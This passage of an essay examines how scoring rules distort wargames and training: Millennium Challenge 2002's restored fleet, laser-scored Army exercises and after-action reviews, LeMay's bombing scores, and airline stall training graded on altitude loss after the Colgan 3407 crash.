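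This addresses the cause much more directly than a ban on repairs, but Lenat might still have won. The other fleets would have carried losses too, and a close battle between two conventional fleets could leave the winner with only a few ships. The organisers would also have to decide what players could buy between rounds, because endurance would again cost almost nothing if players could freely buy replacements. A set of drop tanks for an asteroid cost less than 6 million credits, so 75 sets would cost about 0.04% of the original budget.

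Carrying losses over would also make results depend more on which opponents a player drew. Most of Lenat's opponents resigned early, so his fleet would have entered most rounds nearly intact, while a player whose opponents fought on would have entered with heavy losses. This is a reasonable argument for restoring every fleet between matches at a hobby convention, but a much weaker one if a navy wants to learn from the game which ships to build.

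No battle would follow the final, so the finalists could still sacrifice all their remaining ships unless the organisers also scored what survived. They could use Housman's percentage of value lost for this. That measure alone would have changed little in 1981, because in the typical battle Lenat lost about half his fleet's value and his rival lost all of it. The organisers would also need to fix the simulation flaws separately, since a laser that absorbs damage is even more useful to a fleet that has to fight again.

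## Millennium Challenge 2002 and the power to overrule the score

The *Traveller* organisers changed their rules between tournaments, but the staff of a professional wargame can change a result during play. They need this power because models are sometimes wrong and exercises run short of time, but it also lets an idea's backers protect it from a bad score. In Millennium Challenge, an American exercise in the summer of 2002, the opposing side sank much of the US fleet, and the organisers put most of the ships back into play.

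### The purpose of the exercise

US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the armed services to fight together, ran the exercise from 24 July to 15 August at a cost of about $250 million. More than 13,500 people took part, according to its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", its concept for winning wars in weeks rather than months. The concept relied on operational net assessment, which pooled intelligence from many agencies so that a staff could predict how an enemy would respond. It also relied on effects-based operations, which meant choosing actions, military or not, by their likely effect on that enemy.

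The scenario, set in 2007, put a US force called Blue against Red, the forces of a rogue general in a Gulf state. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue general. Micah Zenko recounts in War on the Rocks that General Buck Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, said beforehand that the exercise was free play and that Red could win. Kernan also expected most of the new ideas to work, according to *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, a DVIDS military news story from before the exercise.

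The planning documents left less room for failure than Kernan had promised. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) quotes the command's analysis plan, under which the experiment would succeed if it validated, refined, modified or revised the concept. The plan did not list rejecting the concept as a successful outcome.

### The attack and the ruling

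Blue gave the rogue general a list of demands with a deadline of 10 a.m. Eastern time on 27 July. After trying twice to open talks and seeing more amphibious ships enter the Gulf, Van Riper decided to strike first. He knew Blue could intercept electronic messages, so couriers carried the most sensitive orders and airfield towers controlled aircraft with flashing lights instead of radio. On 26 July about two-thirds of the aircraft for the attack flew a rehearsal over land, and Blue did not react.

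The real strike seems to have come the next morning. *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* (Jones, 2024) describes how missiles from commercial ships and radio-silent aircraft overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank nineteen ships, including the carrier, within ten minutes. Other accounts put the number at sixteen. Van Riper's own report lists small boats among the assets that had minimal effects, although retellings tend to give swarms of them a large part.

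A retired naval officer with thirty years in surface warfare judged the damage ship by ship. The control group, which ran the exercise and had the final say on results, then ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, the group had worked backwards from the ships Blue needed to continue.

Red lost much of its freedom over the following days. On 29 July the exercise director began bypassing Van Riper and sending instructions to Red's simulation staff. The staff were to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and if that failed, to turn off the remaining systems in the simulation. New rules barred Red, but not Blue, from starting a fight between nine in the evening and nine in the morning, though Jones's summary reads like a general ban. Van Riper gave up command of Red and stayed on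 as an adviser.

By 5 August Blue could not gather enough force to retake four disputed islands, so the control group had Red script a surrender on two of them. Blue also failed to find the rogue general, and from 5 August the staff scripted his location until a Blue raid killed him, as planned, on 9 August.

### The case that Red found a real weakness

The control group had one technical reason to doubt the result. Its linked computer models did not allow one of Blue's defensive missiles to shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. When the staff discovered this, the naval expert removed every hit from an air-launched missile and recalculated the losses, which saved one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*.

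Blue also had warning from an intelligence summary dated 15 July, which noted that Red's aircraft were training in a way consistent with a near-simultaneous strike by air- and surface-launched weapons. Operational net assessment was meant to turn such clues into a prediction, but Blue's staff did not make one. The details of the simulation affected this failure much less than they affected the number of ships sunk.

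The simulation helped Blue too. Blue's ships fired 67 more missile interceptors than the Navy would have owned in 2007, even if the first fifty had arrived a year early. Red could launch ballistic missiles only in fixed time windows and with advance notice, because the organisers had connected the simulation to real military systems. The control group had also forbidden Red to lay mines or fire on US ships from merchant vessels in the seventeen days before the exercise opened, so Blue's carrier group reached the Gulf unopposed. Umpires who correct only the flaws that hurt one side bias the result, even when every correction is sound.

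Several of the later limits had nothing to do with the fleet, so the tight schedule for live ships does not explain them. One example is the script that Blue needed to find an enemy general.

### The case that Red exploited the simulation

The organisers had a better defence than most retellings suggest. Kernan presented it at a Pentagon briefing on 17 September 2002 with Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments. According to the transcript, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), real ships were practising landings for the exercise and had to keep to narrow training lanes. The software moved the simulated ships to match, which suddenly put a fleet that would normally have stayed over the horizon in plain view of the enemy coast. Red attacked at about that time.

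The staff had also switched off part of the ships' defences. The Navy's model assumed a conventional battle at sea, and in waters full of civilian traffic the simulated ships had begun firing on commercial ships and aircraft. Both problems were flaws in the simulation. A real fleet would not jump towards a hostile coast because of a training lane on the other side of the world. The naval expert's recalculation did not cover the ships' positions.

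Time was also short. The whole exercise had about seventeen days, and because of the war in Afghanistan, the command had its C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that it made no sense for Blue to be destroyed on the first day and sit idle for the other thirteen. Scripts are also normal in war games, and Slate explained that many require set attacks and responses, while fewer allow free play.

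Some wargame designers would support overruling a computer. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study by the research organisation CNA and the Naval War College, advises using models to move play along, not to measure a player's success. An umpire who let a faulty model of sea combat end a three-week exercise would be doing the job badly.

Kernan told reporters that only two of the command's four main concepts were ready to go forward. Effects-based operations and net assessment were not. Cash, who could see both sides' plans, said that net assessment had obviously failed, and had wondered before the strike why Blue's staff could not see it coming. The staff had an excuse, because their headquarters had replaced another at less than two weeks' notice.

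### What the record settles

Both sides agree that Red sank the fleet in the simulation and that the organisers restored it, but they disagree about what came later. Kernan insisted at the briefing that the command had preconceived nothing. Yet the command acknowledged in its final report that it had constrained Red to the point of scripting the end state, and that the script ensured a Blue victory. That settles the largest part of the argument in Van Riper's favour. Blue's success after 29 July is therefore not evidence that the new concepts would beat an enemy who was free to respond.

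The record contains little evidence for the popular objection that Red's small boats carried missiles too heavy for them and that its motorcycle couriers delivered orders instantly. Kernan and Cash had every reason to raise these points in September 2002 but mentioned neither. If the boats had minimal effects, any lack of realism in them could hardly have decided the battle. Van Riper does not say how fast the couriers moved in the simulation, so the objection about them is possible but unproven.

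Nobody knows how many ships would have survived if they had been over the horizon with all their defences working. The command could have rerun the attack on its computers with both flaws corrected, but it seems never to have published such a test. Most likely, Red found a real blind spot in Blue's staff work and the flaws inflated Blue's losses.

### A ruling that served two purposes

The shortage of time justifies putting the ships back into play, but not ruling that they had survived. The control group could have recorded the loss of nineteen ships, issued Blue a new fleet and carried on with the training. Instead, if Van Riper is right about its method, the group decided how many ships had survived one day based on how many it needed for the next. The loss remained in the files, but Jones found that the 752-page final report called it only "moderately unsuccessful".

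Players found the perverse strategies in Frank's experiment and the *Traveller* tournaments, but in Millennium Challenge the organisers had one available, since they could raise a concept's score by changing the ruling without changing the concept. A special forces raid shows how this can happen without anyone inventing a result. Members of the control group gave Blue's staff the intelligence for the raid directly. On 1 August Blue's commander cited the plan for the raid as a sign that net assessment worked. According to Van Riper, the staff only later worked backwards to connect the raid to the net assessment database.

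According to Zenko, the command had done something similar a year earlier in an exercise called Unified Vision. The umpires assumed that future sensors would let Blue destroy Red missiles that Blue's commander had never located. The command then told Congress that the exercise had corroborated effects-based operations.

Players learn from such rulings too. Blue's officers could conclude that losing a fleet matters little and that someone will switch off the enemy's radars on the day of the landing. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) reports that the control group restored Blue's forces several times and took capabilities away from Red each time, until Blue could hold its own. Red therefore has an incentive to win less and to use good tactics sparingly so that it can keep them, which defeats the purpose of having an opponent. Nobody measured whether the participants learned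 these lessons, but Cash reported that one corps commander would never fight the same way again.

### Pressure from sponsors, bosses and senior players

Weuve and colleagues call a wargame healthy if it meets its objectives, and they call the reason for a failure a pathology. One pathology is a preordained outcome, where a player who tries to win breaks the game. Another is the use of a model outside the conditions its designers assumed, which fits the way the fleet's defences were modelled. They also warn that sponsors often have hidden objectives alongside the stated ones. The directive for Millennium Challenge had asked for both a demonstration and a test. By Weuve and colleagues' definition, the exercise was fairly healthy as a demonstration but unhealthy as a test.

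*Your boss, players and sponsor* (Downes-Martin, 2012) explains why a game's staff give in to pressure. Downes-Martin, a professor at the Naval War College, borrows three risk factors from a study of scientific fraud. The people who committed fraud thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. All three can apply to a large wargame without anyone being dishonest. Kernan said the command had a high degree of confidence in its concepts. Nobody was going to repeat a $250 million exercise to check them.

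Senior players can do as much harm as sponsors. Downes-Martin once watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game during play and seriously damage its results. Kernan and Cash might have seen Van Riper, also a retired three-star officer, in the same way. Cash complained that Van Riper had ignored the personality the designers had written for the rogue general. But Van Riper had written in his report a month earlier that he had used that personality, which included a willingness to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded the mainland.

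The control group refused to let him use them, but its reasons varied. On 29 July the exercise director said it did not suit the character. On 1 August the reason given was that Blue's response would require more secrecy than the exercise allowed. Kernan later told reporters that the transport aircraft could not wait for the chemicals to clear. All of these reasons may have been true, but having several to choose from lets an umpire refuse almost anything.

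### Separate events, independent umpires and a public log

Anderson and Dilegge's first rule is never to mix a seminar wargame, an experiment and an exercise with real forces. Kernan had come to a similar view by September 2002 and said he would prefer to test concepts mostly in simulation, where the staff can stop, reset and repeat. A command could let Red play freely on computers several times, then run a scripted exercise for the troops that nobody counts as evidence. But live forces reveal problems that a model's designers never thought of, and Congress had ordered a combination of live forces and simulation.

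The two writers would also bar a concept's developers from running or analysing the game. In Millennium Challenge, they say, the command's concept staff oversaw Blue, Red and the control group. Anderson served on the Red team, so this is a participant's complaint, but Cash confirmed that the same directorate had developed the concepts and designed the experiment. To protect independence, Downes-Martin wants the game director's organisation to have funding that the sponsor does not control, and the director to have no career interest in the outcome. Independent umpires would still need to restart some games. Before play, they should list the known flaws on both sides and decide how to correct them, while nobody knows which side the corrections will help.

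The easiest remedy is to log changes to the game. Downes-Martin advises a director ordered to change a game to explain the likely damage, obey if the chain of command insists, and record the source of the change and its effects in the game report. Anderson and Dilegge say the control group promised Red such a record of the earlier runs, but it never appeared. Van Riper's report comes close to one, because he rated how much most of the restrictions harmed the assessment, from "minimal" to "very significant". But he saw only Red's side, and he classified the report secret. The Pentagon released it 22 years later, with redactions. A log can restrain umpires only if people outside the command can read it soon after the game.

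The log should also cover the moves that umpires forbid. On 27 July Red wanted terrorists to shoot down a civilian aircraft that was helping to move Blue's forces. The control group refused because the computer that processed Blue's deployment had too little memory to change the plan. Red never made the attack, so a log of only overruled results would have left it out.

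## Laser-scored army exercises and the after-action review

Army field exercises once depended on umpires' judgement, much as the control group in Millennium Challenge could decide afterwards how many ships had sunk. From the 1970s the US Army replaced much of that judgement with equipment that registers hits, and replaced the umpire's closing lecture with a discussion called the after-action review. Soldiers could exploit flaws in the equipment, and the review was partly a way to deal with those flaws.

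### From umpires to lasers

*Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999), a history published by the US Army Research Institute, describes how umpires used to judge assaults by the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. This gave units a reason to be loud, which is usually a bad tactic near a real enemy.

In 1971 the Army's chief of staff, General Westmoreland, asked a board of officers for better ways to train units. The board liked the idea of lasers but expected them to take at least twelve years, so the institute developed a stopgap. Each soldier wore a number on the helmet and had a six-power telescope on the rifle. To shoot an opponent, a soldier read the opponent's number through the telescope, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller. The controller passed it to a controller on the other side, who declared the casualty.

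The laser version, the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System (MILES), arrived in 1980. A transmitter on each weapon sends out a beam when the soldier fires, and detectors on helmets, harnesses and vehicles pick it up. The victim hears an alarm and can no longer fire. According to a DVIDS story, the beam also carries information about the weapon, so a rifle shot does not count against a tank.

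The Army first used MILES on a large scale at the National Training Center, which it set up at Fort Irwin, California, in 1981. *Army Training* (1986), an audit by the US General Accounting Office, describes a unit's visit as 14 intense days of exercises. Visiting units fought a resident force of about 1,500 soldiers who used Soviet tactics and drove American vehicles altered to look Soviet. The center recorded radio traffic, video and vehicle positions, and 126 observers watched the units. This material went into a review after each exercise. The lasers do the adjudication and nobody needs to award victory points, but a count of destroyed vehicles is a tempting score.

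### Bushes, batteries and artillery

Soldiers distinguish concealment, which hides them, from cover, which stops bullets. A bush provides only concealment, but in a MILES exercise it also works as cover because its leaves block the laser. *Army Wants to Finally Replace Decades-Old MILES Gear* (Cox, 2021) quotes Colonel Michael Simmering, who ran the operations group at the National Training Center, complaining that soldiers could hide behind a bush while a machine gun fired at their position. He also complained that the gear could not reproduce a tank shooting through a building. *Idea 437* (2006), a blog post, quotes a RAND report's warning that laser vests "equate concealment and cover", a dangerous lesson for troops who already confuse the two.

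These descriptions of the flaw are credible, but the evidence that soldiers exploit it on purpose is anecdotal. Simmering was in a good position to see it happen but gave no figures. In the forum thread *What is your opinion of MILES gear?* (Beaver, 2015), a sergeant wrote that it was too easy to remove a battery or hide behind a small pine tree. Removing the battery is cheating, but hiding behind the tree breaks no rule, and a soldier might do it without thinking about lasers.

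The nearest thing to a measurement is a survey of about 210 soldiers who tried MILES at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 1978, but it is weak evidence for any particular bad habit. *Human Factors Evaluation of the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System* (Actkinson, 1980) reports that 45% saw improper training in the use of terrain to a great or very great extent. That is consistent with the bush problem, but the soldiers answered almost the same way about every skill on the list, from 38% for reconnaissance to 48% for movement. The figure was 41% even for planning, which has little to do with what stops a laser. And 80% credited MILES with good training in the use of terrain, so if the same soldiers answered both questions, at least a quarter of them held both opinions.

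Actkinson also found faults in the harness. The battery pack pulled the helmet backwards, so a soldier shot in the face might not register a hit. The detectors also glinted in the light, which gave away the wearer's position at 1,500 metres or more.

Lasers travel in straight lines, so they can't reproduce artillery fire, in which shells drop from above onto people the gunners can't see. In the 1978 survey, 72% of soldiers found their vulnerability to direct fire realistic, but only 46% said the same of indirect fire. Observers have to assign artillery casualties themselves. For one guided mortar round, Morrison and Meliza describe how observers check the call for fire and the gun crew's procedures, and then someone tells the observer nearest the target to declare the vehicles dead. In an exercise with many such weapons, the observers could easily fall behind. A platoon that makes the mistake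 of bunching up behind a ridge might then avoid the losses that real shells would cause. This is an inference from how the system works, and neither the survey nor Simmering's complaints document soldiers planning around this weakness.

A bush can block a laser but would not stop a real bullet. This is a flaw in the simulation, and the proper fix is better equipment. In 2021 the Army hoped to replace MILES within two to five years with a system that could also simulate weapons that hit people behind cover. By late 2023, according to the National Training and Simulation Association (2023), the Army's senior leaders had ruled out buying another laser system, and a general named optical devices and devices paired with GPS as possible replacements.

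The Army tolerated the flaw for four decades partly because the alternatives were worse. The telescopes had a similar flaw, since nobody could shoot a soldier whose number was hidden by leaves, but squads that trained with them still improved in ways that would matter in combat. Researchers placed an observer across a danger area that the squads had to cross. The observer usually heard conventionally trained squads coming and saw most of their soldiers before the first one crossed. With squads trained on the telescopes, the observer usually heard nothing and saw very few soldiers beforehand. Those squads also succeeded more often and lost fewer people. The new method rewarded soldiers for staying quiet, whereas the umpires' rule had rewarded noise. John Poole, a retired Marine officer, makes a related case for lasers in *Live Fire & Maneuver or MILES*. He argues that units should judge success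 by the casualties they avoid and that MILES exposes procedures that don't suit the situation.

### How an after-action review works

The squads in that trial had after-action reviews as well as telescopes. One model for the review was the "interview after combat" developed by S. L. A. Marshall, an Army historian in the Second World War, who gathered the survivors of a battle and led them through it with questions. The review was also a reaction against the umpire's critique, in which the senior umpire lectured the unit on its errors long after an exercise had ended. Soldiers resented a verdict that rested on one person's opinion. When researchers first tried the telescopes, the soldiers began meeting on their own to work out who had shot whom. The institute built a formal method around these meetings in the mid-1970s.

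A trainer who observed the exercise and does not belong to the unit usually leads the review. Beforehand, the leader collects the records and picks the events worth discussing. A platoon's session lasts 30 to 45 minutes and a battalion's about two hours. The leader opens with the exercise's objectives and the unit's mission, then asks open questions until the participants agree on what happened. They then discuss why it happened and decide what to change, and the leader closes with a summary.

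Morrison and Meliza give an invented example in which the enemy destroys a tank platoon crossing open ground because a second platoon was not in place to give covering fire. The umpire's critique might blame the second platoon. In an after-action review, the company first establishes that its plan required covering fire and that the second platoon arrived late, then looks for better ways to coordinate fire with movement.

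A win or loss helps to establish what happened in a battle, but a unit also needs to know how it moved, reported and fired to explain the result. A company can win because the enemy took a wrong turn, and if it were told only that it won, it would learn to repeat whatever it happened to be doing. The designers of SIMNET, a network of tank simulators that the Army introduced in the 1980s, at first wanted the battle's outcome to be the main measure and allowed no instructors. The Army later added standard tasks, trained observers and frequent reviews.

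Army guidance for reviews includes the rule "discuss tactics, not gaming", and it expects leaders to point out results that would have been different in combat. Leaders can therefore correct for a flaw in the simulation without new equipment. If a squad survived because a bush blocked the laser, the leader can ask what a real machine gun would have done. But the hit record doesn't include blocked beams, so the leader has to learn about the bush some other way. The machine gunner who fired at the squad would know, which is a good reason to invite the opposing force to the review. Larry Word, a former observer at the National Training Center, recommended inviting them because they give a fuller picture of casualties.

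### Evidence that reviews work

The Army's early trials compared the whole training package with conventional training and never evaluated the review separately, so they do not show how much the reviews contributed. The squads might have learned to move quietly from the telescopes alone.

Later research on debriefing in many fields gives better evidence. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples and found that debriefing improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average debriefed person or team would do better than about 75% of those without a debriefing. Keiser and Arthur (2021) combined 61 studies and found a slightly larger effect, 0.79. These are large effects for such an inexpensive method, but they do not settle whether reviews discourage perverse strategies, because a review that taught squads to look for thick bushes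 would also raise their scores in the next laser exercise. To test that, researchers would have to measure something the lasers do not detect, such as how often soldiers choose positions that would stop a bullet.

### Where reviews fall short

A review depends heavily on its leader. In a 1987 study of six battalion-level exercises run on a computer simulation, researchers transcribed the reviews and classified every comment. Most comments came from the battalion commander, the review's leader and the company commanders. Participants rarely gave or asked for the reasons behind a decision. The most serious problem was that leaders did not use questions to guide the discussion. Without such questions, a review goes back to being more of an umpire's lecture, and the leader won't learn whether a squad chose its position to protect itself from real bullets or only to block lasers.

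The records also have gaps. In 1986 GAO found that the National Training Center's instruments missed some shots, hits and kills and displayed some working vehicles as destroyed, mainly because they lost track of vehicles in valleys and trenches. The Army had told Congress that it would use the data to assess its units and weapons, but its analysts judged the data too unreliable for that. Observers still found some of the data invaluable in reviews. A tank crew wrongly marked as dead can correct the mistake during the review, but nobody would notice the same mistake in a table of averages.

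Lessons also fade when units go home. The printed reports they took away sometimes ran to more than 1,000 pages, with solutions missing or hard to find among the details. GAO's *Military Readiness* (1999) found that high turnover and too little training time kept units from working on the weaknesses the centers had identified.

Even a good after-action review does not stop soldiers from wanting to win. After two weeks in the field at Fort Carson, one group playing the enemy complained about returning to barracks because it wanted to keep fighting. Trainers welcome this enthusiasm, but it resembles the absorption in the game that Frank saw in Swedish cadets. Because the review comes after the battle, a unit can take part sincerely and still use bushes as cover from the lasers the next morning. No one seems to have measured how often this happens.

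### Good scores under easy conditions

Reviews can't make up for an exercise that was too easy. GAO found in 1999 that the Army's training centers routinely limited the opposing force's mines, artillery and tactics because units were arriving poorly prepared. At night, the opposing force's scouts could destroy only a set number of vehicles with artillery, so that the visiting unit had enough left to start its mission in the morning. This let weak units practise something, but an Army official said many commanders went home with an unrealistically high opinion of their units. Assessments at home bases could be even more generous. In another audit, GAO found that all seven battalions it examined did worse at the centers than their home-base ratings suggested.

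US Strategic Air Command, which flew the country's nuclear bombers, had a similar surprise in January 1949. Its new commander, Curtis LeMay, had asked for the crews' bombing scores and found them too good to believe. In *Strategic Air Warfare*, a group interview with four generals, LeMay recalls that the crews were flying at 12,000 to 15,000 feet because their radar worked poorly at combat altitude. They were also aiming at a raft carrying a reflector that showed up clearly on radar. LeMay ordered every available bomber to make a simulated attack on Dayton, Ohio, from 30,000 feet and later said that not one crew completed the mission as briefed.

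LeMay wanted to shock the command, and the official history is less damning than his account. *How LeMay Transformed Strategic Air Command* (Meilinger, 2014) reports that one group scheduled 15 bombers, of which six turned back and three failed to "drop" because their radar malfunctioned. The average miss was two miles. An editorial note to the interview gives a slightly smaller miss of 5,000 to 10,000 feet and says that the crews aimed at standard reflectors even over Dayton. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted in the blog post *Bombing Dayton Ohio* (2017), writes that they were ordered not to aim at reflectors. LeMay admitted that there were thunderstorms. The weather and the broken equipment explain part of the failure, but practising at low altitude had let the command tolerate radar that did not work at the altitude where it would have to fight.

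LeMay then banned reflectors and frequently changed the targets, altitudes and approach routes. From December 1949 the best crews could also win immediate promotion, based partly on their bombing scores, which gave everyone a stronger motive to chase points. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that scores had improved by 500 percent by 1950. The scores of 1948 had looked excellent too, so this figure alone would prove little, but crews could no longer earn high scores by learning one easy target.

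## Stall and upset training in airline flight simulators

For years, simulator checks graded airline pilots on losing as little altitude as possible when the aircraft came close to a stall, although a pilot must give up altitude to recover once the aircraft has stalled. After Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed in 2009, investigators considered whether this training had contributed. Investigators had also examined a simulator exercise after American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in 2001, but the fault in that exercise was how the simulated aircraft behaved rather than the grading.

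### Why a stalled aircraft has to lose altitude

A wing meets the oncoming air at an angle, called the angle of attack. A larger angle gives more lift up to a critical point, beyond which the air no longer flows smoothly over the wing. The wing then stalls, even if the engines are working perfectly. Lift falls, drag rises and the pilot has less control over roll.

Slow flight brings an aircraft closer to a stall. Lift depends on the square of the speed, so a slower wing needs a larger angle of attack to hold up the same weight. Pulling the nose up sharply also brings a stall closer, because the wing then has to carry more than the aircraft's weight, and the stalling speed rises with the square root of that load.

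To recover from a stall, the pilot pushes the control column forward, which lowers the nose and reduces the angle of attack. The aircraft descends and picks up speed. Engine power helps, but drag at high angles of attack may exceed the available thrust, so power alone will not end a stall.

Many airliners have a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column as a warning, usually at 5 to 7 knots above stall speed. Some also have a stick pusher, which automatically moves the column forward if the angle of attack keeps increasing. A pilot who reacts promptly to the shaker can usually recover using engine power with hardly any loss of altitude, because the wing has not yet stalled.

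### Grading pilots on altitude loss

Before 2009, US airlines had their pilots practise recovering at the stall warning, but not from a full stall. The test standards of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) called for "minimal" loss of altitude, and an earlier version had set a limit of 100 feet. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that Colgan Air still taught the 100-foot limit. According to its report *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), some of Colgan's check pilots failed anyone who strayed more than 100 feet from the assigned altitude, while others were less strict.

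In a typical exercise, the pilot started at 180 knots, at least 5,000 feet above the ground, with the engines at idle, and held altitude while the aircraft slowed. When the stall warning came, as everyone in the simulator expected, the pilot called "stall", increased power and kept the aircraft level until the speed returned.

This scoring rule serves its purpose at the stall warning, because reacting quickly reduces the altitude lost. It conflicts with that purpose once the wing has stalled, when a pilot who holds the nose up to save altitude keeps the wing stalled and eventually loses far more. The checks never reached a full stall, so a pilot could pass every one of them with a technique that would fail there.

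The rule rewarded adding power and holding the nose up, but not pulling it higher. Colgan's pilots said that a good recovery usually took a little forward pressure to stop the extra power from raising the nose. The captain of Flight 3407 had previously flown the Beech 1900 at another airline, where the stall profiles included a blunter instruction not to lower the nose or let it fall.

### Colgan Air Flight 3407

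On the night of 12 February 2009, a Bombardier Q400, a twin-engined turboprop, was approaching Buffalo, New York. Ice had formed on the aircraft, and as a precaution a switch was set to trigger the stall warning at a speed 15 knots higher than normal. The crew had forgotten the switch or failed to consider it, and had chosen a landing speed of 118 knots, which was right for an aircraft without ice. With the switch on, it should have been 138 knots.

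The pilots had been chatting instead of attending to the approach, and neither reacted as the speed fell. At 131 knots the stick shaker went off and the autopilot disconnected, though the aircraft was not yet close to stalling. Within a second, the captain pulled the column back with 37 pounds of force, and then added power, but less than the procedure required.

The pull used up the safety margin. The early warning had come 20 to 22 knots above the level-flight stalling speed of about 110 knots. But the pull raised the load on the wing to 1.4 times the aircraft's weight, which would raise the stalling speed to about 130 knots (110 × √1.4), and by then the aircraft had slowed to 125 knots.

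The wing stalled and the aircraft rolled steeply to the left. The stick pusher activated three times, and the captain pulled against it each time, the last time with a force of 160 pounds. The first officer raised the flaps without an order, which made the stall worse. The aircraft hit a house about 27 seconds after the first warning, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

### What investigators attributed to Colgan's training

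The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's inappropriate response to the stick shaker. It listed four contributing factors, none of them stall training: the crew's failure to monitor airspeed, their conversation when the rules forbade it, the captain's poor management of the flight, and Colgan's inadequate procedures for choosing speeds in icing conditions.

In its findings, the board called the captain's control inputs "inconsistent with his training" and attributed them to startle and confusion. It said that a crew who applied the training properly should have recovered, but also found that the industry's training had not fully prepared the pilots for an unexpected stall and did not cover recovery from a full one. The board came closer to blaming the altitude standard in its analysis, where it wrote that the captain had "responded as trained" in adding power, apparently to maintain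 altitude, and that such training might harm a pilot's response once a stall had developed.

The NTSB suggested that three gaps in training might explain the captain's confusion. Simulator sessions had not covered the switch that made the stall warning activate earlier. The pilots had also always known that a stall was coming, and they had always been flying by hand, so they had never experienced the autopilot disconnecting during a warning. None of these gaps was a fault in how the training was graded. The board also noted at a public meeting that the training followed standard industry practice.

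The altitude standard therefore explains at most part of what happened. A pilot who had learned only that standard would have added full power, kept the nose roughly level and probably survived, because the wing had not yet stalled. The standard more plausibly influenced what came next, when the captain needed to push the nose well down but kept pulling back, though confusion could also explain this.

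Colgan destroyed the paper forms with the captain's simulator grades after recording that he had completed the course, so nobody can check his behaviour against those grades. Earlier records show that he received unsatisfactory grades for recovery in the landing configuration in two simulator sessions and failed several flight tests. The board thought fatigue had probably impaired both pilots but could not tell how much.

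A NASA video that Colgan showed its pilots may also have influenced the crew. It covered ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back of the aircraft. Pilots recover from a tailplane stall by pulling back and reducing the flaps, the opposite of the response to a wing stall, and this is what the two pilots did. The NTSB considered a deliberate tailplane recovery unlikely, because the aircraft showed none of the symptoms described in the video and the captain never mentioned such a recovery. It still found that the video could mislead pilots, because the Q400 was not susceptible to tailplane stalls.

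Some time after the accident, another Colgan crew lost track of the same switch on a night approach to Burlington, Vermont, and the stick shaker surprised them. The captain pushed the control column forward, applied full power and landed safely, so Colgan's training evidently did not make the fatal response inevitable. The comparison is rough, because this captain was already flying by hand and had probably heard about the crash at Buffalo.

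Other evidence suggests that the wrong response was common. One Colgan check pilot estimated that about 75% of the pilots shown the stick pusher in the simulator tried to override it. In two earlier accidents, a test flight in 1996 and a Pinnacle Airlines flight in 2004, the pilots also failed to lower the nose. A trained habit of protecting altitude could explain these responses, but so could an untrained instinct to pull away from the ground.

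### How the FAA changed the grading

In July 2010, five months after the accident report, the FAA sent airlines a safety alert about the altitude standard, *Possible Misinterpretation of the Practical Test Standards (PTS) Language* (2010). The agency said that some training programmes had wrongly turned "minimal loss of altitude" into a fixed number of feet. It had meant the phrase to allow for the aircraft's weight, its starting altitude and other conditions. The word "misinterpretation" slightly understated the FAA's own part in the error, since its standards had once contained the 100-foot limit.

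The FAA made a fuller change in August 2012 with an advisory circular, AC 120-109, *Stall and Stick Pusher Training*. The agency told examiners to stop grading recoveries on altitude loss, and it eliminated training profiles that stressed immediate maximum thrust and little or no loss of altitude. Pilots now had to recognise the stall promptly, apply the correct procedure and stay within the aircraft's limits. The FAA acknowledged that some pilots would need to unlearn what previous instructors had taught them.

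The FAA revised the circular in 2015 and updated it in 2017. The 2017 version, *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training*, keeps the ban on grading pilots against a fixed altitude loss and warns that a recovery at high altitude will probably take several thousand feet. It also advises examiners that if the stall warning sounds again during a recovery, the pilot may have fallen back on the old habit of raising the nose too soon to save altitude, or may have handled the controls too roughly.

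Altitude matters most on an approach, where there is little to spare, but a pilot cannot preserve it by holding up the nose of a stalled aircraft. The FAA advises pilots to recover from the stall before climbing away, even if the ground-proximity warning sounds. Examiners must still consider how well the pilot used the available altitude and speed, so the new criteria do not reward a needless dive.

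The new criteria require more judgement, because two examiners can disagree about whether a response was prompt but would read the same number from an altimeter. This reduces consistency less than it might seem, since Colgan's examiners had already disagreed about how to apply the altimeter reading.

The FAA also had to decide when a pilot should begin the recovery. In 2012 it wanted examiners to grade pilots on responding to the first sign of a stall, even one that came before the stick shaker. Under the revised circular, pilots on a check must wait for the actual stall warning, because a pilot who reacts to an earlier low-speed alert never demonstrates the recovery. In a realistic training flight, the pilot should still act on the alert. Pilots on a check must therefore allow a situation to develop that they should prevent in service, which is acceptable only if they understand why.

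### The American Airlines upset exercise

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, took off from New York behind another airliner and flew through its wake turbulence. The first officer responded by pushing the rudder pedals hard left and right several times. The tail fin broke off under about twice the maximum load that engineers expect in service. The crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

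The rudder is a movable surface on the fin that swings the nose left or right. It can also make the aircraft roll, but only after a delay, because the aircraft must first start moving partly sideways through the air. A pilot who uses it to level the wings may see too little roll at first and then too much, and may respond with a large input the other way.

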